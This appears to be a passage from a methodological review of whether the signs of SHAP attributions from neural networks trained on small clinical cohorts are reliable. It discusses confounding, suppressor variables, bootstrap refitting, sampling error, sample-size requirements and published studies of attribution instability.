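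They attribute the remaining reversal to the make-up of the cohort. Patients with good leg function at the first visit often have disease that began in the speech muscles, breathing muscles or arms, which tends to have a worse outcome. This is plausible, although the model already had separate inputs for onset in the speech muscles, arms and legs, which should have accounted for much of the difference. The other leg scores suggest another explanation. If two patients have the same lowest score over six months, the one who started higher has lost more function. A positive coefficient for the first score may therefore reflect rapid decline, which is a bad sign in ALS. Comparing death rates across initial leg scores, in all patients and then within each type of onset, would test their explanation. Refitting the regression without the lowest and highest scores would test the other.

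### The defence that SHAP describes the model

Defenders of SHAP can reply that it was never meant to describe the disease. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020), which Lundberg co-authored, argues that marginal SHAP is true to the model and is the right choice when the goal is to explain the model, as when a bank must explain why it refused a loan. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on loan data and set each applicant's features to the average one at a time, in the order of their SHAP values. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted log-odds of default much more than following the conditional one.

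For questions about the world, they recommend conditional SHAP. They tested it on gene measurements from leukaemia patients, simulating a drug response as the sum of 40 of the 1,000 genes plus noise. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes. Since all 40 genes raised the simulated response, this is evidence about finding relevant features, not about their signs.

One of their own examples shows that a feature's effect in a model can differ from its effect on disease, even with plenty of data. They trained a linear model on a US health survey of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. The marginal SHAP values correctly showed that the model's predictions fall as blood pressure and waist circumference rise, but it would be absurd to conclude that people should raise either one to improve their health.

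Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) answer in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that an explanation of the model alone is not enough for clinicians and researchers to judge whether a model is sound, discover new relationships, or find something to treat. Each of these uses requires that a feature with a nonzero attribution be statistically associated with the outcome, which Haufe and colleagues call the statistical association property. SHAP attributions lack this property. For example, a model may use age only to correct a blood pressure reading for the patient's age, and a doctor who sees that it predicts lower risk for older patients may reject a good model.

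They also question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. In their second example, $x_1=y-x_2$, where $y$ is the outcome and $x_2$ is unrelated to it. The best model is $x_1+x_2$, which equals $y$ exactly. The weight of $x_2$ is 1, yet the model's output is independent of $x_2$ across patients. Raising $x_2$ in a real patient would lower $x_1$ by the same amount and leave the prediction unchanged. The prediction rises only when an analyst edits $x_2$ in the data and leaves $x_1$ alone, as ICE curves and marginal SHAP do.

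The defence is sound, and Haufe and colleagues do not dispute that SHAP computes something definite about the model. But it supports only statements such as "the predicted risk fell as the value rose". An author who relies on it cannot make claims (c) and (d), and Günther and colleagues note that marginal SHAP values are commonly misinterpreted as real-world statistical or causal relationships. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) compared attributions with known true effects and found that SHAP did not reliably recover their direction, even from models with high accuracy.

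Requiring a raw association also has a weakness, because two features can matter together when neither does alone. Suppose two independent risk factors are each present in half of all patients, and an outcome occurs only in patients who have exactly one of them. Neither factor alone is then associated with the outcome. *cc-Shapley*, which shares two authors with the Haufe paper, makes this point with the product of two yes-or-no features (the example works if they are coded −1 and +1, but not 0 and 1). A missing raw association therefore does not prove that a feature is irrelevant, but it does rule out the claim that patients with higher values have the outcome more often.

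### Confounding and treatment decisions

Even when the model and the patient data agree on a direction, changing the feature may not change the outcome. For example, La Cava and colleagues used health records from 1,200 people to identify apparent treatment-resistant hypertension (high blood pressure that persists despite several drugs). Their method searches for short formulas, so a person can read the whole model directly. One of the model's six rules raises the predicted probability if the patient's highest recorded blood calcium was above 10.1 mg/dL.

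The patient data support that direction. The odds of an elevated maximum calcium were 4.4 times as high in people with the condition as in others. But elevated calcium was also more common in people who had spent more days on thiazide diuretics, a class of blood pressure drugs that can raise calcium. Doctors prescribe more drugs to patients whose blood pressure is hard to control, so the high calcium may result from the treatment. In that case, lowering calcium would not lower blood pressure, and doing so by stopping the thiazide could raise it. La Cava and colleagues also mention overactive parathyroid glands, which raise calcium and are associated with hypertension. Treating the glands might help those patients. The rule has the same sign in both cases, and neither the model nor a SHAP plot can show which one applies to a patient.

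SHAP's own documentation warns against reading SHAP values as causal effects. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, describes a simulation of 10,000 subscribers who all received a discount of some size. Sales staff gave larger discounts to customers who seemed less interested, just as doctors give stronger drugs to sicker patients. The discounts slightly increased renewals in the simulation, but the model learned that customers with larger discounts renew less, and SHAP showed this faithfully. The relationship was confounded because the model had no measure of how much each customer needed the product, which influenced both the discount and the renewal. No analysis of the model can correct this.

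Measured confounders are easier to handle. In the same simulation, advertising had no effect on renewal but was correlated with two features that did, and the model attributed a positive effect to it. Dillon and colleagues corrected this with double machine learning. They predicted advertising and renewal from the confounders, then found no significant relationship between the two sets of prediction errors (p = 0.85). The method requires a list of confounders based on clinical knowledge. It also requires several well-fitted models, which are hard to get with data from only 200 patients.

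Some clinical papers state this limit clearly. *Machine learning algorithms for predicting glycemic control and weight loss outcomes*, a study of patients on a class of diabetes and weight-loss drugs, says that its influential predictors may be markers of severity or complex treatment rather than causes of the response. Padmanabhan and colleagues add that a high SHAP value may reflect an unmeasured factor.

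### Checks to run on the cohort

The first check is the raw association between the feature and the outcome. An analyst can report the feature's AUC on its own, or the frequency of the outcome in each third of the feature's range, with a confidence interval. In the Wilming example, this check shows that $x_2$ has an AUC of 0.5. In a small cohort, the interval will often be too wide to establish the direction. If the true AUC is 0.5 and 50 of 100 patients had the outcome, the estimate will typically fall between 0.39 and 0.61. With 15 deaths among 300 patients, the range is 0.35 to 0.65. A SHAP plot does not reduce this uncertainty, because the network learned from the same 15 deaths.

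A related check correlates the feature with the model's predictions for the patients, without changing any values. In the Wilming example, the suppressor's correlation with the predictions is zero, although its SHAP values fall in a straight line. A clear SHAP slope without this correlation suggests that the model uses the feature to correct another one. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) builds a similar correction into local explanations of nonlinear models, which reduced false attributions on benchmark data with known answers.

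An adjusted regression instead shows whether the outcome becomes more common as the feature rises among patients who are alike on the other variables in the regression. For the suppressor, it gives −7.03 in log-odds, the same direction as the network. This agreement shows that the network has learned a real pattern at fixed $x_1$, and an author may report the pattern if the sentence includes that condition. It is not evidence that patients with high $x_2$ do better in general. Adding the other variables one at a time shows which of them reverses the sign, and that variable is where to look for an explanation. With 15 deaths, a regression can adjust for one or two variables at most.

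A correlation matrix shows which signs may depend on compensation between features, as in the ALS study, but a fixed cut-off can miss some of them. The two features in the Wilming example have a correlation of 0.8 within each group of patients but only 0.53 in the whole cohort, because the disease adds variation to $x_1$. A rule that removes one feature from every pair correlated above 0.8 would therefore keep both. Pairwise correlations can also miss redundancy across a whole group of features, such as the percentages of different white blood cells, which add up to 100.

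When several features measure nearly the same thing, the best remedy is to group them. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* notes that SHAP can divide credit arbitrarily between creatinine and the kidney filtration rate estimated from it, or between systolic and mean arterial pressure. The analyst can add up the SHAP values of such a group for each patient and plot the sum against one representative measurement. Suppose a regression has coefficients of +1.0 per point for the first leg score and −1.6 per point for the lowest one. A patient two points above average on both gets SHAP values of +2.0 and −3.2, which sum to −1.2. Better leg function therefore lowers the predicted risk, even though one of the coefficients is positive. In a network with interactions, the sum only approximates the value that the group would get as a single feature. Changing the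 scores together and recording the prediction is a more direct test.

Adding up SHAP values is less useful for a suppressor and the feature it corrects, because they play different roles. Combining them before training is clearer, for example by replacing age and blood pressure with blood pressure relative to the normal value for that age. The sign then applies to a quantity that clinicians can interpret, and they can check its raw association with the outcome as for any other feature.

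## Checking the direction against a new sample and a new training run

All the checks so far use one cohort and one trained network. Training on another 300 patients from the same hospital, or on the same 300 with another random seed, might have reversed the direction. An analyst with only one cohort can estimate this risk by repeating the analysis many times and counting how often the direction changes. The meaning of the count depends on which part of the analysis they repeat.

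### Three sources of variation

The direction of a SHAP attribution can change because different patients entered the study, because the network started from different random weights, or because of explainer noise, which comes from sampling in the SHAP calculation. Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, point out that a larger cohort reduces the variation from the choice of patients but doesn't fully remove the variation from training. Averaging several networks reduces the variation from training. Explainer noise is separate from both, and calculating SHAP values exactly, which is often feasible in a small cohort, removes it.

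| Step repeated | Held fixed | What the variation measures |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP calculation | Patients and network | Explainer noise |
| Training with a new seed | Patients | Training randomness |
| Drawing patients and training with a new seed | Nothing | Patient sampling and training randomness together |

If the SHAP values are not exact, explainer noise also affects the second and third rows. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, therefore use separate seeds for the model and the explainer, and vary one while holding the other fixed. On their smaller datasets, retraining generally caused more disagreement than the explainer did. They also found that the Kernel SHAP seed did not control which groups of features the software sampled, so fixing a seed doesn't guarantee identical values. Running the calculation twice with the same seed will show whether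 the values match.

Drawing new patients with the same training seed does not isolate patient sampling. The starting weights are the same, but every batch contains different patients and training takes a different path. To separate the two sources, the analyst can train $S$ networks with different seeds on each sample of patients and record a number such as $d_{bs}$, the feature's average slope in the network trained on sample $b$ with seed $s$. Then

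$$\text{sampling variance}\approx \operatorname{Var}_b(\bar d_b)-\frac{1}{S}\,\overline{\operatorname{Var}_s(d_{bs})}$$

where $\bar d_b$ is the average over the seeds for sample $b$, and the last term is the average variance between seeds divided by $S$.

*Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Miller and Blume, 2026) compares how much predicted risks vary across new training samples and across random seeds, using simulated data with 500 training patients. For patients with a true risk of 0.4 to 0.5, the middle 95% of a two-layer network's predictions spanned 0.491 across new samples and 0.137 across seeds alone. For logistic regression, the spans were 0.260 and 0. The network's span across seeds was a little over a quarter of its span across samples, although the abstract calls the two effects comparable.

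The training seed can greatly change a model's explanations. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026), the top five SHAP features from two training runs of a neural network overlapped by only 0.38 on average, where 1 means identical lists. The overlap was 0.76 and 0.80 for two kinds of tree model.

### Sampling error without any model

The simplest case has one feature, one outcome and no network. If the true correlation is $\rho$ and both variables are normally distributed, the chance that the correlation in a sample of $n$ patients has the wrong sign is approximately

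$$P(\text{wrong sign})\approx\Phi\!\big(-\operatorname{artanh}(|\rho|)\,\sqrt{n-3}\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and artanh is a standard transformation that barely changes small correlations. For $\rho=0.1$ and 60 patients, the expression in brackets is −0.76 and the chance is 22%.

| True correlation | 60 patients | 100 patients | 300 patients | 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
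| 0.05 | 35% | 31% | 19% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 16% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 6% | 2% | 0.02% | Under 0.01% |

A correlation of 0.1 is weak but not unusual for a clinical predictor. If half the patients have the outcome, this correlation means the feature's average differs by about 0.2 standard deviations between patients with and without the outcome, which gives an AUC of 0.56.

When an outcome is rare, a cohort gives less precise comparisons than its size suggests. With 15 deaths among 300 patients, comparing the averages of those who died and those who survived is about as precise as it would be with 57 patients, half of whom died. If the true difference is again 0.2 standard deviations, the estimated difference has the wrong sign in about 22% of such cohorts, the same as with 60 patients split evenly between the two groups.

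No explanation method can remove this error, and a flexible network can add to it. If the network's learned slope varies twice as much between samples as the plain correlation does, the 22% rises to 35%.

### Refitting the whole pipeline

Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, describe how to use bootstrap samples, random draws from the cohort itself, to test whether predicted risks are stable. They warn that SHAP values from an unstable model will themselves be unstable. Their procedure needs only a few changes to test directions:

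1. Draw a bootstrap sample of the same size as the cohort, at random and with replacement, so that some patients appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Repeat on this sample everything that led to the original network, including imputing missing values, selecting features and tuning. Train the final network with several new seeds.
3. Compute SHAP values for the patients left out of the sample, using the patients in it as the background set.
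4. Record each feature's direction by one rule chosen in advance, such as the sign of the rank correlation between the feature and its SHAP values. Record "no direction" if selection dropped the feature or the correlation is too close to zero.
5. Repeat at least 200 times, and report the share of all refits in which each feature had a positive, negative or no direction.

The second step matters because selection and tuning are unstable. When Riley and Collins tested LASSO on 752 patients with 27 candidate predictors, 20 of them noise, it kept different noise variables in different resamples and dropped some important predictors. Tuning a random forest automatically made its predictions much less stable than choosing a shallow tree depth in advance. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* that the procedure works for any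 model, including deep learning, and can account for predictor selection.

Each bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the patients, which is 22 patients in a cohort of 60 and 110 in a cohort of 300. Testing on these patients avoids setting aside a permanent test set, which would take patients that a small cohort needs for training. In one of Riley and Collins's examples, reserving 300 of 752 patients to recalibrate a random forest raised the average difference between original and refitted predictions from 0.019 to 0.045.

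However, each refit explains different patients, which causes some of the variation. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) found that 37% of feature pairs had an unstable importance ranking across 50 models when each model had its own split into training and test patients. The figure was 23% when the split stayed the same and only the training seed changed. The paper attributes the difference to the test patients, but a new split also changes the training patients, so this comparison can't separate the two effects.

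About a quarter of the patients appear at least twice in a bootstrap sample. If the pipeline then splits the sample to tune the neural network or decide when to stop training, copies of one patient can land on both sides, and memorising that patient looks like successful prediction. Software should therefore keep all copies of a patient on the same side of the split. Riley and Collins also warn that in a very small cohort an outlier may enter a sample several times and have a large effect.

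Correlated features complicate selection in step 5. *State of the art in selection of variables and functional forms* describes two variables that can replace each other. Every refit selects one of them, but each appears in only about half of the refits, so neither looks important. Summing the SHAP values of such a group before recording its direction avoids the problem.

*RoSHAP* (2026), which also averages SHAP results over bootstrap refits, suggests that 10 refits may be enough instead of 1,000, because 10 bootstrap samples together include nearly every patient. But 10 refits are too few to estimate sign agreement. If the true agreement is 85%, the estimate has a standard error of 11 percentage points with 10 refits, compared with 2.5 points with 200.

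If the seed matters, the analyst can average the predictions of networks trained with different seeds. Matijevic and Yau (2026), in *Bootstrapping-Based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, object that such an average is harder to interpret because each network uses the features differently. But the average's SHAP values are the average of the networks' SHAP values, provided that the networks share a background set and that the averaging and the explanation use the same output scale. Matijevic and Yau instead train a single network with a penalty for departing from the predictions of networks trained on bootstrap samples. Either approach can reduce training noise, but neither can correct the direction if the association happens to have the wrong sign in the cohort.

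### What high agreement does not prove

Bootstrap samples are drawn from the cohort, so their results scatter around the cohort's result rather than the population's. Suppose the true correlation is +0.1 but a cohort of 60 happens to have a correlation of −0.15. About 87% of bootstrap samples will then also have a negative correlation, so the analyst will report 87% agreement on the wrong direction. Only about 3% of cohorts would have a correlation this negative or lower for a given feature, but a study with 16 features is more likely to have at least one such error.

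A feature with no effect passes an 85% agreement rule about 30% of the time. Its agreement on whichever sign is more common is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 50% and 100%, and the range from 85% to 100% is three-tenths of that. Half of these passes make the feature look harmful and half make it look protective. A larger cohort doesn't lower the pass rate. Among 16 features with no effect, about five would pass.

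For a plain correlation, agreement $A$ is therefore a p-value in another form:

$$p\approx 2\,(1-A)$$

If 85% of refits agree on a feature's direction, that corresponds to p = 0.30. Reaching the usual 0.05 requires 97.5% agreement. Testing 16 features with a standard correction for multiple tests raises the requirement to 99.8%, which 200 refits cannot measure reliably. A network's directions also vary with the random seed, which lowers agreement whether or not a feature has a real effect.

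The rule also misses most weak effects. With a true correlation of +0.1 and 60 patients, a feature passes with the right sign in about 39% of cohorts and with the wrong sign in about 4%, so about one in twelve of the features that pass has the wrong sign.

Refits can also agree closely on a direction that misleads readers about the feature. The suppressor variable in the earlier example would get the same negative direction in nearly every refit, and confounding by treatment would also recur. Riley and Collins stress that the bootstrap examines stability only in the population the cohort came from, so a claim about other hospitals needs data from those hospitals. Even then, one matching sign is weak evidence, because a feature with no effect has a 50% chance of showing the same direction in a second cohort.

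### Short cuts that make agreement look higher

The most misleading shortcut is to resample the patients and recalculate SHAP values without retraining the network. This measures only how much the result depends on which patients are explained. If the network is close to linear, the rank correlation between a feature and its SHAP values stays at +1 or stays at −1 across resamples, so agreement is 100% whether or not the direction is correct.

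Selecting features once on the full cohort and then refitting only the final model can make noise look reliable, unless the analyst also checks how often each feature is selected. The strongest of 16 features unrelated to the outcome typically keeps the same sign in about 98% of bootstrap samples, because the analyst picked it for its strength in that cohort. Repeating the selection in each sample would show that the feature drops out of many refits. *A landmark-based dynamic prediction model for anastomotic leakage after rectal cancer surgery* kept the selected predictors fixed across 1,000 bootstrap samples because repeating the selection was computationally impractical, but it separately checked how often each predictor was chosen over 200 samples.

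In five-fold cross-validation, each network trains on four-fifths of the cohort, and any two networks share three-quarters of their training patients. Because of this overlap, a feature with no effect has a correlation of the same sign in all five training sets about 53% of the time, compared with 6% for five separate cohorts. Repeatedly drawing a random four-fifths of the cohort, as Park and colleagues did, has the same weakness. The correlations vary only half as much as they would between separate cohorts, and a feature with no effect passes an 85% rule about 60% of the time.

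A single seed gives no information about training randomness, and a few seeds give little. If a direction depends entirely on the seed, three runs will agree by chance one time in four. *Sequential Bootstrap for Out-of-Bag Error Estimation* (2025) reports that, in tests on random forests, the effect of a new sampling method had the same sign with three particular seeds on several datasets but averaged very close to zero across 100 seeds. Even perfect agreement across 1,000 seeds shows only that the direction is stable across training runs, because every run uses the same patients.

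### How many patients the guidance asks for

For many years, researchers aimed for at least 10 patients with the outcome for each predictor. *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model* (2020) considers such rules too simplistic and proposes calculations for the specific setting. One of them limits overfitting in a regression model:

$$n=\frac{P}{(S-1)\,\ln(1-R^2/S)}$$

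$P$ is the number of coefficients considered, including those for predictors that selection later drops. $R^2$ is the expected share of variation explained (in the Cox–Snell version), and $S$ is the factor by which the coefficients should shrink to suit new patients, usually set at 0.9. With 7 predictors and an $R^2$ of 0.08, as in Riley and Collins's heart attack data, the required sample is 752 patients, including 53 deaths. With 16 predictors and everything else the same, it is about 1,720 patients, including about 120 deaths.

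Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, cite a 2023 review in which 73% of prediction models using logistic regression had fewer patients than the recommended minimum.

Meeting the minimum sample size doesn't make individual predictions stable, because the calculation is designed around the average risk and overall overfitting. With 752 patients and 7 predictors, a patient whose original predicted risk was 0.4 had predictions from about 0.2 to 0.6 when the model was refitted. With 300 patients and 21 deaths, an original prediction of 0.5 ranged from 0.1 to 0.8 after refitting. A model whose predictions vary this much is a poor basis for explaining why one patient's risk is high.

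Neural networks have no comparable formula and usually need more data. Silvey and Liu (2024), in *Sample Size Requirements for Popular Classification Algorithms in Tabular Clinical Data*, trained models on growing samples from 16 large health datasets, half of them artificial versions of smaller real ones. They recorded the sample size at which the AUC came within 0.02 of its value on the full dataset. The median was 696 patients for logistic regression and 12,298 for a neural network with one hidden layer of 20 units, with a range of 1,824 to 180,835 for the network. Silvey and Liu left most of the network's settings at their defaults, so a carefully tuned network might need fewer patients.

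Shamsutdinova and colleagues compared several methods on three clinical examples and found that machine-learning models needed 5 to 10 times as many patients as logistic regression on average, with estimates from 2,000 to tens of thousands. These sample sizes are for predictive performance and don't show how many patients a claim about direction needs, because models that predict equally well can differ in the direction they give a feature's effect (model multiplicity).

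*Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) tested networks that had already learned from many other tables, in simulations with 200 to 3,000 patients, including a setting with only about six events. These networks still needed adequate data, at least to predict risks that match how often the outcome occurs.

Finding only the direction of one prespecified feature's association with the outcome takes fewer patients and doesn't require a neural network. If the true correlation is 0.1 and half the patients have the outcome, about 270 patients keep the chance of a wrong sign to 5%, and about 540 keep it to 1%. If only 7% have the outcome, and the feature's mean still differs by 0.2 standard deviations between patients with and without it, keeping that chance to 5% takes about 1,040 patients.

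## What repeated training on small biomedical datasets has shown

If retraining a network on the same patients reverses the direction SHAP assigns to a feature's effect, that direction was due to chance in training. Several research groups have trained models repeatedly on biological and clinical data and found that SHAP values varied widely, even among networks that predicted equally well. Most of these groups compared the importance of each feature and ignored the sign of its SHAP values. The few that tracked direction found it fairly stable, but they used models other than neural networks.

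### Perfect predictions, different explanations

Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency of feature attribution in deep learning architectures for multi-omics*, trained networks to tell influenza-infected human lung cells from healthy ones. They had 60 samples, half of them infected, with measurements of 2,146 proteins, 241 lipids and 120 other small molecules in each. A harder task had 115 samples, 2,849 features and four groups: healthy cells and cells infected with one of three versions of another influenza virus.

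The researchers trained on three-quarters of the samples. Every training step used all of these samples, so the only sources of randomness were the starting weights and dropout, which switches off random units during training. They then ran Deep SHAP on the training samples and ranked the molecules by mean absolute SHAP value.

On the two-group task, every network separated the held-out samples perfectly (AUC 1.0), but the importance rankings of the molecules differed between runs. A molecule could rank among the most important after one run and below the median after another. Some molecules that usually ranked near the bottom occasionally reached the top, so a researcher who trained only one network could have reported one of them as a marker of infection.

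To test whether the molecules that replaced one another across runs had the same role in the cell, Claborne and colleagues linked the ranked molecules to Gene Ontology terms, a standard vocabulary for what genes do. Different runs tended to produce different top-ten terms, so the biological interpretation changed too.

Infection probably alters many molecules at once, and 45 training samples can't determine which of them a network should use. When Claborne and colleagues trained random forests on only the top tenth of the molecules, the average AUC was still 0.98 to 1.0. They compared these forests with ones trained on all the molecules but not with ones trained on a random tenth, so the result may mean only that almost any subset contains enough signal.

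The rankings also depended on design choices that clinical papers rarely discuss. Adding random noise features to the data for one type of molecule pushed real molecules of that type down the ranking. In networks whose protein branch started with 128 units per layer, resizing the layers to match the added noise kept the rankings steadier than fixed layer sizes did, but lowered accuracy on the test samples. With 512 units, the rankings were steadier when layer sizes stayed fixed.

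Prediction is easier with cultured cells than with patients, who vary much more. The laboratory had grown five replicates for each condition and time point, and replicates of the same kind were probably in both the training and test sets. Most clinical networks also have 10 to 30 inputs, not thousands, so one feature can less easily replace another. Still, the experiment shows that even a perfect test score is no evidence that a network's explanation would stay the same after retraining.

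### Retraining or explainer noise?

Claborne and colleagues varied the training, while Hwang and colleagues varied the training and the SHAP calculation separately. Their smallest dataset covers 392 women of Pima heritage and is used to predict diabetes from eight features, such as glucose and body mass index. They trained on 313 of the women and explained the predictions for the other 79. They also used records on 988 German loan applicants and two financial datasets with about 45,000 people each. On each dataset they tried a decision tree, a random forest, boosted trees, a standard neural network and a transformer adapted to tables.

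Hwang and colleagues repeated each step with five seeds, which gives ten pairs of runs to compare for every person. On the small datasets, retraining generally caused more disagreement than the explainer, though not for every type of model. On the two large datasets, the explainer caused more. This pattern would make sense if models trained on less data vary more by chance, but the datasets also differ in subject and features, and they don't claim that size is the cause.

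Explainer noise was easy to remove for the diabetes data. When the transformer was fixed and the background was 100 randomly drawn patients, the top three features differed in 30% of the pairs and the top feature in 5.9%. When Hwang and colleagues used all 313 training patients as the background, the disagreement rounded to zero. Because there were only eight features, the calculation could also cover all 256 groups of features.

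This solution depends on having few features. Hwang and colleagues also used a dataset on heart rhythm disorders with 420 patients and 278 features. They kept each network fixed and recalculated its SHAP values five times, sampling 1,024 groups of features each time. The most important feature differed in 34–38% of pairs of recalculations, and the top three differed in 78–84%. In a study with few patients and hundreds of inputs, SHAP sampling can therefore add serious noise to that from unstable training.

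All of their retraining runs used the same patients, so they measure only the effect of the seed.

### Earlier work on random seeds

A group at Durham University had shown earlier that networks with identical designs can give very different explanations. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed, in *Agree to Disagree*, fine-tuned a standard image network on 77,483 chest X-rays to detect fluid in the lungs. They changed only the random seed, then trained a simple classifier to look at the SHAP values for an image and guess which of two networks had produced them. If the classifier is right with probability $M$, the consistency of the two networks is

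$$C=1-2\,|M-0.5|$$

Consistency is 1 if the classifier can only guess and 0 if it is always right. The X-ray networks averaged 0.33, so the classifier identified the source about 83% of the time. The networks detected fluid with about 76% accuracy, and the standard deviation between networks was only about one point.

On a set of handwritten digits, several networks had a consistency close to 0, while a support vector machine scored 0.94. This difference shows that the randomness of network training causes much of the inconsistency, but it doesn't measure the effect of training on different patients.

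Random forests have a similar problem. In *Stabilizing Machine Learning for Reproducible and Explainable Results*, Vos, van Eijk and colleagues (2024) trained them on nine datasets. When they changed the seed from 42 to 43 on 683 breast cancer records, the top feature stayed the same but the next four changed. On their smallest medical dataset, with 34 healthy people and 14 with Alzheimer's disease, they kept the same seed and changed only the validation method. The two lists of the top five features shared only one feature, a score of daily functioning.

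To fix this, they left out one person at a time and trained up to 400 forests on everyone else, each with a new seed. Whenever a forest classified the left-out person correctly, they recorded its most important features. A vote among the resulting sets, up to 400 per person, produced a list that no longer changed with more trials. For the Alzheimer's data, four of the top five features had p-values below 0.001 in an earlier analysis.

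That agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the earlier analysis used the same 48 people. Voting over seeds also removes only the randomness in training the forests, because all 400 forests for a given person were trained on the same 47 others.

Later work has addressed some of the gaps. The Durham group turned to tabular health data and tried to train networks that agree with one another. In 2026, Hwang and colleagues separated the effect of the random seed from that of the explainer, and Claborne and colleagues tested whether the unstable features were at least biologically equivalent.

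### Why an unstable ranking is not an unstable direction

Claborne, Hwang, Vos and their colleagues all ranked features by importance, which has no sign. A feature's rank can change while its direction stays the same. For example, Hwang and colleagues describe a loan applicant to whom the transformer gave a 0.94 probability of being a bad risk. The explanations for this applicant were unusually unstable, and no two of the five runs had the same top three features. The existing credits feature ranked anywhere from 2nd to 11th, with SHAP values from 0.004 to 0.084, but its value was positive in all five runs, as were the values of the other five features they list.

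The direction of a feature's effect can also reverse while its rank stays the same. Suppose one network's log-odds rise by 0.3 for each standard deviation increase in a feature and another's fall by 0.3. The mean absolute SHAP value is the same in both, so comparing rankings would not reveal the reversal.

The Durham measure can miss the same reversal. If patients' values are spread evenly around the mean, the SHAP values from those two networks have exactly the same distribution. A classifier given only a SHAP value, without the patient's value for the feature, could only guess which network produced it, and the consistency would be a perfect 1. In an image with thousands of pixels, however, many small differences can together let the classifier distinguish the networks easily, even if no important region has changed sign.

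Rankings give indirect evidence about direction. A molecule that ranks at the top in some networks and below the median in others has a small effect in the latter, and small effects are more likely to change sign between runs. Direction therefore most needs checking for features whose rank changes a lot, but the size of the change in rank doesn't show how often the direction reverses.

### Studies that tracked the direction

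Coppola, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia*, studied 206 children in three Italian hospitals, 42 of whom needed oxygen. Of the nine types of model they compared, an SVM had the highest AUC, at 0.97. Its five leading features kept the same direction in 94% to 99% of 100 bootstrap runs.

A paper about direction should report this kind of figure, and the result is encouraging for a small cohort. For a plain correlation, the conversion given earlier turns 94% agreement into a p-value of about 0.12 and 99% into about 0.02, so the evidence is stronger for some of the five features than for others. Respiratory distress was one of the leading features across the models. Doctors generally followed guidelines that list marked respiratory distress as a reason to give oxygen, so the definition of the outcome partly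 guarantees the direction of this feature's effect. The agreement figures are also for the SVM, not the study's neural networks, one of which had an AUC of 0.90.

Park and colleagues' study of nurses gives reason not to trust directions just because they are steady, since the directions hardly changed between refits but the models predicted poorly. The two most important features were changes in nurses' participation in hospital affairs, with a positive direction, and in staffing, with a negative one, so the models predicted smaller gains in compassion for nurses who reported larger improvements in staffing. Neither feature was statistically significant in an ordinary regression on the same nurses. Park and colleagues call both features exploratory and recommend testing them in intervention studies before managers act on them.

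Chakravarthy looked for gut bacteria whose logistic regression coefficients had different signs in different patient cohorts. A type of bacterium was flagged if it was among the 20 most important features in at least two cohorts and its coefficient passed the 8-of-10 rule described earlier, with a positive sign in one cohort and a negative sign in another. Chakravarthy chose the threshold before seeing any results and treats it as a description rather than a test, because the ten fits share most of their patients.

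For a plain correlation, a bacterium unrelated to the disease would pass the 8-of-10 rule in one cohort about 80% of the time. In two cohorts, it would show steady but opposite directions about a third of the time. Opposite directions in two small cohorts are therefore weak evidence that the disease works differently in them.

### Requiring every good model to agree

*Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) proposes a stricter approach, which shows users only the statements about feature attributions that hold for every model in the Rashomon set. This set contains all models whose performance is within a chosen tolerance of the best one. The explanation gives a feature a sign only if the sign is the same in all of these models, and it ranks one feature above another only if the order is the same in all of them, so some pairs are left unranked. For some patients, some of the models may even predict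 above the baseline and others below it.

The earlier example of two correlated features shows what this rule does. The features have a correlation of 0.9, and the best linear model gives each a weight of 0.15, with a residual variance of 1. A model with weights of 0.35 and −0.05 has a mean squared error only 0.8% higher:

$$0.2^2+0.2^2-2(0.9)(0.2)(0.2)=0.008$$

If the tolerance is 1%, both models are in the Rashomon set, so neither feature has the same sign in every model. Their combined effect is consistently positive, because every model within the tolerance gives the pair a positive total weight. Setting both weights to zero would raise the error by 8.6%. An analyst could then report that the prediction rises when both features rise together, but could not report a direction for either one alone.

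Analysts can't list every good neural network, so they train a sample of them. If 5% of equally good networks give a feature the opposite sign, ten sampled networks will all agree about 60% of the time, and 50 will all agree about 8% of the time. In a small cohort, it is also hard to decide how much worse a model can score and still count as good, because the test score is too imprecise to show which models are really worse. Agreement among the models can't correct an association that has the wrong sign in the cohort.

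### What averaging and regularization recover

Averaging SHAP values over independently trained models is the simplest remedy, and it works well against training randomness. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, tested it on boosted trees, where each new tree corrects the errors left by earlier ones. If two features are nearly the same, whichever one the early trees use keeps an advantage in later trees. Caraker and colleagues trained 200 models with varied settings, discarded those that predicted poorly, chose up to 30 that used the features differently, and averaged their SHAP values.

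One study used a breast cancer dataset with 30 features to test a method for making importance rankings more stable. Radius, perimeter and area all measure tumour size, so 21 pairs of features have correlations above 0.9. Each procedure was repeated with 50 seeds, and the average rank correlation between the resulting importance rankings was 0.376 for the usual practice of tuning several models and explaining the best one, and 0.925 for the study's method. Averaging models trained with different seeds gave 0.862, most of the improvement for much less work.

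One study used simulated data with 5,000 cases and varied the data and the training seed separately, with seven versions of each. For a single tuned model, the seed accounted for 41% of the variation in feature importance and the data for 38%. Averaging cut the variation due to the seed by 86% but the variation due to the data by only 31%. After averaging, nearly three-quarters of the remaining variation came from the data.

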